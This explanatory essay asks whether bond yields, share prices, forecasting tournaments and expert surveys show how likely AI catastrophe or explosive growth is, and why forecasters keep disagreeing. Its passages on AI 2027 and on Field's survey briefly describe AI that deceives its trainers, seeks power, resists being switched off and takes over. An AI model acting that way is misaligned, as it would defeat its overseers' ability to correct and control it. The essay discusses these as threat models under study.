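| 50% chance of 15% growth throughout | 4.5 points | 6.2 points |
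| Certain growth of 15% | 13 points | 26 points |

The American ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had risen to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If AI explained the whole rise, investors could be allowing for an extinction risk of 1.3% a year, or for a 17% chance of a decade of 15% growth (with γ at 1). Current yields are therefore compatible with Hubinger's 10%, but much harder to reconcile with investors seeing about a 50% chance of a boom or extinction within ten years.

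Yields are less informative about more distant dates. A 20% chance of extinction before a 30-year bond matures would add only about 0.7 percentage points to its yield. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks that level rules out any strong market expectation of 30% growth soon. He says 5% growth would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

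Real rates are also a poor guide to catastrophes short of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and impoverished the survivors would make savings more valuable, so fear of it would probably push rates down. Permanent disempowerment might not affect rates if people expected to go on earning and spending. Expecting either extinction or a boom would push rates up, so a high rate would not show which one investors expected.

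### Growth forecasts and real rates

Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the argument with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. When expected GDP growth was one percentage point higher, real rates were about 0.6 points higher. The researchers put more trust in regressions that compare changes in expected growth with changes in real rates. The estimates from those regressions ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth.

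The link between expected growth and real interest rates is fairly convincing but weak. Changes in expected growth explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in rate changes. The data also contain nothing like an AI boom, and Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. If their average estimate still applied that far outside the data, 15% growth would add about 7 percentage points to real rates instead of 13.

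They also used the historical pattern to convert the yield at the end of 2022 into a growth forecast of 2.6% a year, but warned that this takes the pattern "far too seriously". The same calculation with today's yield gives roughly 4%, which is well above the median economist's forecast of 2.5% in the survey by Karger and colleagues but far below explosive growth.

The extinction half of the argument has much less support. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how existential risk affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of people who expect to die early. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction could reduce saving even more than the prospect of an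 early death, since there would be no heirs to save for, but only if people believe in the danger and act on it.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Many factors influence the level of interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked instead at how US government bond yields changed around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they tracked yields from 30 trading days before the release to 30 days after.

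Bond yields fell after the release of impressive models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields should have risen if the models had made investors expect a boom or extinction.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number of dates in each year. For a window of 15 trading days on either side, the p-value was 0.039 after a correction for testing many bonds, so falls at least as extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. For the 30-day window it was 0.132, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

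They then divided the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier (p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the two windows), but did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved later. A stricter test, which shifts the whole series of yields forwards and backwards in time, confirmed the fall only in the shorter window. The fall also loses significance if certain pairs or trios of releases are left out, although its direction stays the same. This is decent evidence that AI news moves bond yields, but it rests on only 30 overlapping events.

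The size of the effect is harder to believe. In a simple model where one typical investor sets prices, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the declines total 1.47 and 2.93 points. For the probability of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 points, it must have been at least 2.93% in November 2022. By the formula above, that alone would have put the real rate near 3%, almost twice its actual level. Andrews and Farboodi consider some of the model's assumptions implausible.

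They also checked the extinction explanation by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone shouldn't alter the price of one relative to the other. For longer bonds, the relative price did change, so something else must have contributed.

In August 2026, Christensen and Rudebusch reported a similar pattern with a different measure in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*. They estimated the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, once temporary shocks have faded. In three-day windows around 26 AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 0.01 points per release. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed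 models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run.

### Competing explanations for the fall

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answers the question in its title with "No". On the simplest theory, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. But it would be odd for investors to lose faith in a boom just as forecasters were bringing forward the date of general AI. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, and they discuss three ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

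- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares while workers who hold safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero.
- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a larger share of their gains, so an AI boom could create a flood of savings. The economist Ricardo Caballero has modelled this.
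- **Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the same puzzle. They argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and let it borrow more cheaply.

The evidence for the last explanation looks weakest, because the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Björkegren's result seems to fit the first two explanations better, since open models probably spread the gains more widely, though nobody has settled the matter.

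Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality and replied that wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so the winners' reduced need to save should have the larger effect on rates. They also argue that 30% growth could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. In Maresca's model, however, the winners do not set the price of safe bonds. If that is realistic, low rates are weak evidence against a boom. They would still be some evidence against a widespread expectation of extinction, because extinction would leave no winners.

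### Government debt and data centres

Interest rates can also rise for reasons other than AI. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September 2026 came from real rates, not expected inflation, but that does not identify the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that real rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the projected government deficit grows by 1% of GDP. By that estimate, an increase in the projected deficit of 5% of GDP would explain nearly all of the rise in real rates since 2022.

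AI companies also borrow heavily to build data centres. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably raising interest rates already. The borrowing would raise rates even if the lenders thought the companies' expectations were absurd.

All of this has been hard to confirm. Christensen and Rudebusch found that news about government budgets accounts for only about 20% of the rise in the natural rate since 2020, and that news from Federal Reserve meetings accounts for none of it. They call the rest a puzzle. AI is unlikely to explain all of it, since much of the rise came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Yields are also noisy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the yield rose 0.29 percentage points in ten days in November, about as much as the total fall that Christensen and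 Rudebusch found around AI releases over three years.

### Whether anyone would trade on extinction

Low rates are informative only if people who expect extinction can move them. Chow and colleagues say that if investors are wrong about AI, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds. Someone who expects extinction could bet against existing bonds, which lose value when yields rise. If the ten-year real yield rose by two percentage points overnight, a ten-year bond with no interest payments before maturity would lose about 18% of its value.

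That bet pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Borrowing, as in the prepaid bets, avoids that problem, but people can borrow only as much as lenders allow. A few thousand people with ordinary savings cannot move the price of American government debt. Fund managers could, but they might lose their jobs if they bet on extinction and were wrong.

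Markets usually correct mistakes because people who spot them make money and people who miss them lose it. Extinction breaks this process, as it would an ordinary bet, because nobody would be alive to collect. The process works better for an economic boom, which people who predicted it can profit from. Low real interest rates are therefore better evidence against an imminent boom than against a risk of sudden extinction.

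As the blog Strange Loop Canon points out, someone who sees no possible trade must believe both that they are right and that they can't convince other people in time. The second belief is hard to reconcile with a hope that smaller disasters will alarm the public first. An investor who expects that alarm could still run out of money betting against the market years before it comes.

### Cowen's challenge

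Tyler Cowen has long asked why people who fear AI catastrophe don't bet against the market. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he responds to the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will probably boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. In Chivers's view, betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second.

Cowen recommends keeping an ordinary portfolio and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with strike prices far below the market price. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at the strike price, so these would pay off only in a severe crash. He argues that many paths to catastrophe include a period of panic in which the owner could cash in. He suspects that worried people don't buy the options because, deep down, they doubt that things will get so bad.

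The advice to buy options that pay out in a market crash makes sense for some people, but rejecting it is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and expects a crash beforehand in half of those cases. The chance of such a crash is about 0.5% a year. Ignoring payouts in ordinary crashes, spending $5,000 a year on options would break even only if they then paid about $1 million, or 200 times their cost. The money would also have to be useful in the time left, as it might be to someone who wanted to fund a last campaign to stop AI development but would not be to someone saving for retirement. Buying the options would mainly show that a person expected a crash, so someone who feared a sudden takeover could consistently decline.

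Cowen makes a stronger argument when he says that owning AI shares proves little, because an investor can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on the shares.

### Why AI share prices don't help

Extinction would make shares, cash and bonds all worthless, so an investor choosing between Nvidia and a savings account can ignore that risk. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely might sensibly hold Nvidia for the returns it could bring if humanity survives.

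The price of a share doesn't reveal the risk either. A common formula for the price is

*D* / (*k* + δ − *h*),

where *D* is next year's dividend, *k* is the return investors would require without any extinction risk, δ is the annual extinction risk and *h* is the growth rate of dividends. If *k* is 8%, *h* is 5% and there is no extinction risk, the share is worth about 33 times its dividend. An extinction risk of 1% a year cuts that to 25 times. But if investors also expect dividends to grow at 6%, the price is back at 33 times. A high price could come from investors who see no danger or from investors who see a serious one and expect larger profits if they survive.

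Even a boom without any danger could raise or lower share prices. Each extra point of growth across the economy raises future dividends, but it also adds γ points to the interest rate investors use to discount them. If γ is above 1, share prices in general should fall. Chow and colleagues add that governments might take over a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting response to the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, even though bond yields moved.

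## What resolved forecasts show and why the dispute persists

Bets and market prices reflect what people believe about the future, and most of those beliefs cannot be tested for years. But some forecasts about AI have already resolved, on test scores, company revenue, output and jobs.

The earliest resolved forecasts come from a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. People predicted how well AI would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated the scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind missed by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus came closest. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters'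 were still too low.

### The first results from the XPT

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, is a broader test because it also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. It had 172 questions by the institute's most detailed count. When the institute published its assessment of near-term accuracy in September 2025, 38 of them had known outcomes, including four about how good AI would become. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

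| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made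 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

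FRI also divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast the near future more accurately were about as worried as the rest. This result doesn't favour either side, and the test is weak because participants differed little in accuracy and many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

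The superforecasters' error about the speed of AI progress accounts for only part of their low estimate of extinction risk. In the XPT's follow-up survey, the experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

### Forecasts made since 2025

People who worry about AI have a better record at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most were fairly junior, and the survey reached them mainly through X and a newsletter.

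LEAP, FRI's ongoing panel, draws on a wider range of views. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks several of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own. He gives his own forecast for two benchmarks in the table, and on both he had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
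| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest median) | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (professional hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
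| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest median) | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |

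Software problems and public concern are the exceptions, where forecasters expected too much. Revenue is more interesting because economists often point out that a model can do well on tests without being worth much to anyone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey results largely fit this, but revenue was almost twice what even the survey's unusually bullish forecasters had expected.

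The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also reports that a forecast from that January, of how long a software task AI could complete, already looked clearly too low by early March.

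Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to predict developments too early, and they were only slightly off. Developments they predicted in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. That doesn't make them reliable on everything, but listeners who dismissed their forecasts as sales talk did worse than those who added a year to them.

The survey also asked about dangerous abilities. Its median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and the models reached that level. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The forecasters were closer on cybersecurity and on models acting independently, giving 60% and 65% chances of rating increases that also happened. These are the resolved questions nearest to catastrophe,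 but the ratings measure what a model could help someone do, and they can rise without anyone having been harmed.

Within the group, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. As in the XPT, accuracy over about a year was no guide to whose long-range view to trust.

### *AI 2027* after twenty months

The *AI 2027* scenario made enough dated predictions for its writers to grade their own forecast. They compare how long an advance took in reality with how long it took in the scenario. If an advance takes twelve months in the scenario and sixteen in reality, progress is running at 75% of the scenario's pace.

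*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose especially slowly, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had them rising from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. By November, they thought AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

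The grades depend on the graders' choices. In February, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. In August it dropped the older benchmark predictions, including the slow one, so the two results are not quite comparable. One of the original graphs also contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI can do grew at 66% of the pace shown by the faulty curve, but at 104% of the pace that the project's model should have shown.

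In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in 2026 and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of this. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure. The leading American company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead in early 2026 was at most two months.

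This is a good record for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, and it is evidence that the team understands how AI companies grow and how quickly coding improves. But the claims that matter most for catastrophe are that AI will acquire the wrong goals and deceive the people training it until it can take over, and the scenario places these events at dates that have not yet arrived. Lengthening its timeline by a third delays those events without testing whether they will happen.

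### Output and hiring in late 2026

Economists' expectations have held up much better on the economy as a whole. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the US economy would look like without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went to imports, which don't add to American output, so the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6%, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year since mid-2024.

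That estimate covers only spending, while explosive-growth models are about the ability to produce more with the same number of people. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity so far as "debatable and not large". Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

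White-collar hiring is the most suggestive exception. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that firms never made, so layoff figures would not show it.

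AI is a possible cause, but the timing makes it unlikely to be the only one. The decline began a month after GPT-4's release, when few firms had any use for it. Interest rates had also just risen steeply, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expects recent entrants to remain a small share of new staff at the largest technology companies. Some of the panel's written reasons mention AI.

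Capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters expected, while economic output has grown roughly as economists expected. Ordinary growth in 2026 gives little reason to prefer either side's view, because few people on the AI-risk side had forecast a boom by now. Todd, for example, thought in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, but he also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

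AI companies' revenue may provide a test fairly soon. On Furman's figure for GDP, $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of the American economy. Lifland and colleagues expect the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year at present. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at around $65 billion a year in September 2026. Two more years of fivefold growth would take it to about $1.6 trillion, nearly 5% of today's GDP. Some of that money would come from abroad or replace other spending, but unless revenue growth slows sharply, AI will become easy to see in the national accounts.

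### What survival shows

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and people sometimes count each quiet year as a point for the sceptics. It is a very small point. Suppose someone is evenly torn between two views, one in which AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and one in which the chance is 0.01%. After *T* safe years, Bayes' rule gives the more dangerous view a probability of

0.98^*T* / (0.98^*T* + 0.9999^*T*).

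After five years, this is 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.9995), or about 47.5%. The person has hardly moved from 50% because, under the dangerous view, the chance of getting through those years was already 90%. The table shows the results for longer periods and, for comparison, for a far more pessimistic view.

| Safe years | Probability of the 2% view | Probability of a 10% view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5% | 37% |
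| 10 | 45% | 26% |
| 25 | 38% | 7% |
| 50 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 12% | Under 0.01% |

It would take about 146 years without a catastrophe to reduce confidence in the 2%-a-year view from 50% to 5%. Survival can be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain catastrophe by a given date, but it would not refute Hubinger's forecast of 10% in a decade within a lifetime.

The years up to 2026 provide even less evidence than these figures suggest. Most AI-risk researchers think the danger begins when AI can do its own research or overpower its developers. On that view, as on the sceptics', the hazard in 2023 was close to zero, so humanity's survival that year is not evidence against it.

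Scoring rules have the same difficulty. The Brier score, a common one, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a sceptic's forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The sceptic's score is better by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the Olympiad question, by contrast, the unlikely outcome happened. The experts' forecast of 8.6% would score 0.835, and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score 0.955. Both forecasts were badly wrong, but the gap between their scores on this single question is about twelve times the earlier difference. A logarithmic score would penalize a 0.1% forecast of extinction much more heavily if extinction happened, but no one would be alive to calculate it.

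Forecasters are usually tested on many questions, but a catastrophe on the scale in dispute is a single event. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent events a 10% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of the events happened, a judge would need about 28 of them to tell with reasonable confidence which forecaster was more accurate. Smaller AI disasters could supply some of the questions, but the answers would measure skill at forecasting smaller disasters.

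### Weak arguments and different starting points

Argument hasn't settled the dispute either. The XPT and the adversarial collaboration that followed it produced very little convergence. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an August essay by a sceptic of explosive growth, says the arguments are too weak to move people who start far apart, because their starting points come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. The essay cites Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which leads to infinite output under some assumptions and business as usual under others, but doesn't show which assumptions to make.

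Bayes' rule shows how this could work even among reasonable people. It multiplies a person's odds by the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more likely that evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. In the adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, the concerned group finished at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Suppose both then learned something that they agreed was twice as likely if a catastrophe was coming. The concerned group would go to 33% and the sceptics to 0.24%. Both groups' odds would have doubled, but the gap between them would have grown from about 20 percentage points to 33. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming, which is as strong as nearly eight independent discoveries like the first.

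The essay concedes that its explanation is nearly true by definition, since anyone can call an argument weak once it has failed to persuade. It also can't be the whole explanation. During the XPT, the superforecasters halved their probability of a year of growth above 15%, while the experts stayed at 25%. If the experts had heard the same arguments and judged them equally strong, they should have dropped to about 14%. These medians are a rough guide because many participants dropped out, but the two sides seem to have disagreed about the strength of the arguments as well as their starting probabilities.

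### What Aumann's theorem rules out

Ideal reasoners should not end up in this kind of standoff, according to a well-known result in economics. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of their resulting probabilities for some event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

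Suppose Chloe and David each start by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Chloe then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, which raises her odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. David finds separate evidence that is four times as likely if it isn't, which lowers his odds to 1 to 36, or 2.7%. They tell each other their new numbers but not what they found. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been and include it. Both end up back at 10%.

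The proof extends this to any pattern of information. Chloe's number is common knowledge, so she would give the same number whatever private information she had, as long as it was consistent with what is common knowledge between them. Her probability of the catastrophe given only the common knowledge is the average of the numbers she would give in each of these cases. Those numbers are identical, so the average equals the number she actually gives. The same reasoning applies to David, and because they share a prior, their numbers must be equal.

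Forecasters who keep disagreeing must therefore break at least one of the assumptions. The theorem applies only when both people are forecasting the same event. Most public arguments about P(doom) don't meet this condition, but FRI's studies do because they defined the outcomes carefully. The participants in the adversarial collaboration also knew one another's forecasts fairly well, so a lack of common knowledge can't explain much of the gap there. If private information had caused the gap, eight weeks of sharing that information should have closed most of it.

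The two remaining assumptions are that both people share a common prior, which fails if Asterisk is right, and that each trusts the other to have reasoned well. Chloe can use David's 2.7% as evidence only if she believes he arrived at it properly. An AI-risk researcher who thinks superforecasters just assume that little will change, or a superforecaster who thinks that worried people chose their careers because they were worried, will treat the other side's number as a sign of bias and learn almost nothing from it. It is hard to tell from outside which assumption has failed. The remedies differ, because a record of good forecasts could repair trust but would not change anyone's prior.

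### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

Some AI-risk researchers suspect that people who dismiss the danger have never looked at the case for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew various ideas, including instrumental convergence, which underlies Carlsmith's argument that a capable AI would seek power. Of those who answered, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The 21% given in the abstract as the share who had heard of it can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The least concerned respondents tended to know the least about such concepts.

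The respondents fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw it as a potential agent that might resist. But the split was not clean. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

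Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. It is also unclear whether reading about AI safety makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't know how the systems work.

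Unfamiliarity probably explains why many working AI researchers dismiss the subject, but it can't explain the doubts of the sceptics in FRI's collaboration, who spent a median of 80 hours on the project and could list the other side's best arguments. Nobody has given economists a test like Field's.

### What people accept as evidence

Informed people seem to rarely disagree about the present facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

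One of their pairs is Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who considers the risk negligible. Both describe today's technology in much the same way, so no measurement of a current model would settle their disagreement. LeCun expects people to develop defences as they have after earlier breakthroughs, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that a failure of control would leave no second chance, and that controlling a superintelligence permanently would require extremely complex software that never contains a bug.

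Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, and few of them are economists. About three-quarters of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, so the models had to supply the missing premises, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Even so, the FRI study reached a similar conclusion using a different and much slower method.

The results of 2026 have changed few minds, partly because even an astonishing result has almost no bearing on the dispute if both sides think that the danger depends on something else. AI now solves novel mathematics problems, several years before the 2030 deadline in FRI's 2023 collaboration, but both groups there had said that this would barely change their forecasts.

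Economists typically want a pattern in past data, and a model that fits it, before they expect a break with the past. AI-risk researchers give more weight to theory, to experiments in which models misbehave and to reports from people inside the laboratories, because the first case of a new danger can't have a track record. Neither standard is unreasonable, but people who use the economists' standard will be late to recognise anything truly new, and those who use the researchers' will raise false alarms. How much of each kind of mistake a person will risk depends partly on how much harm they think it would do.

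Professional incentives push forecasts in the same directions. An economist who forecasts 20% growth without a model calibrated on historical data will struggle to publish the forecast, and will look foolish if it is wrong. Someone who runs an AI-safety organisation would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is 0.1%, because donors and colleagues got involved believing it was higher. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where forecasts of dramatic change are usually wrong.

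There is little direct evidence on how much incentives matter. The XPT's rewards for accuracy did not make the two groups converge, but those rewards are small compared with career incentives, so this is only weak evidence against the incentives explanation. Pointing to incentives also doesn't help determine which group is correct, because both have them.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

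Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a forecaster could base such an estimate on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's orbit, or on personal judgement. There are no similar past events and no such theory of AI, so only personal judgement is left, which they consider guesswork in numerical form. They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting very unlikely events, which is the problem with the Brier score described above. They think a government should have better grounds than these estimates for restricting what people may build.

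The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anybody writes them down. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* per person and would remove a fraction *f* of the risk, and let *V* be the value of a life. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of everyone dying is above

*p* = *C* / (*f* × *V*).

If a measure costs $1,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk, and a life is valued at the $10 million that American agencies use, the benefits exceed the cost when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if it has declined to estimate it.

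The reply is correct, but a decision gives much less information than a forecast. It shows only whether somebody's estimate is above or below a threshold, and officials might reject the measure because they doubt that it would remove a tenth of the risk. The calculation also shows when the two sides can agree on a measure without settling their dispute over numbers. At a threshold of 0.1%, FRI's concerned participants, at 20%, and its sceptics, at 0.12%, should both accept the measure if it worked over the whole period of their forecasts. If it cost $20,000 a person, the threshold would be 2%, and they would disagree.

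Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer precautions that make sense under many estimates therefore works well for measures that require little sacrifice, such as reporting incidents or testing models before release, but helps much less with those that require a lot. A long halt to frontier development would be a serious mistake if the risk is 0.01% and well worth it if the risk is 20%, so a government deciding whether to impose one has to judge which estimate is closer.
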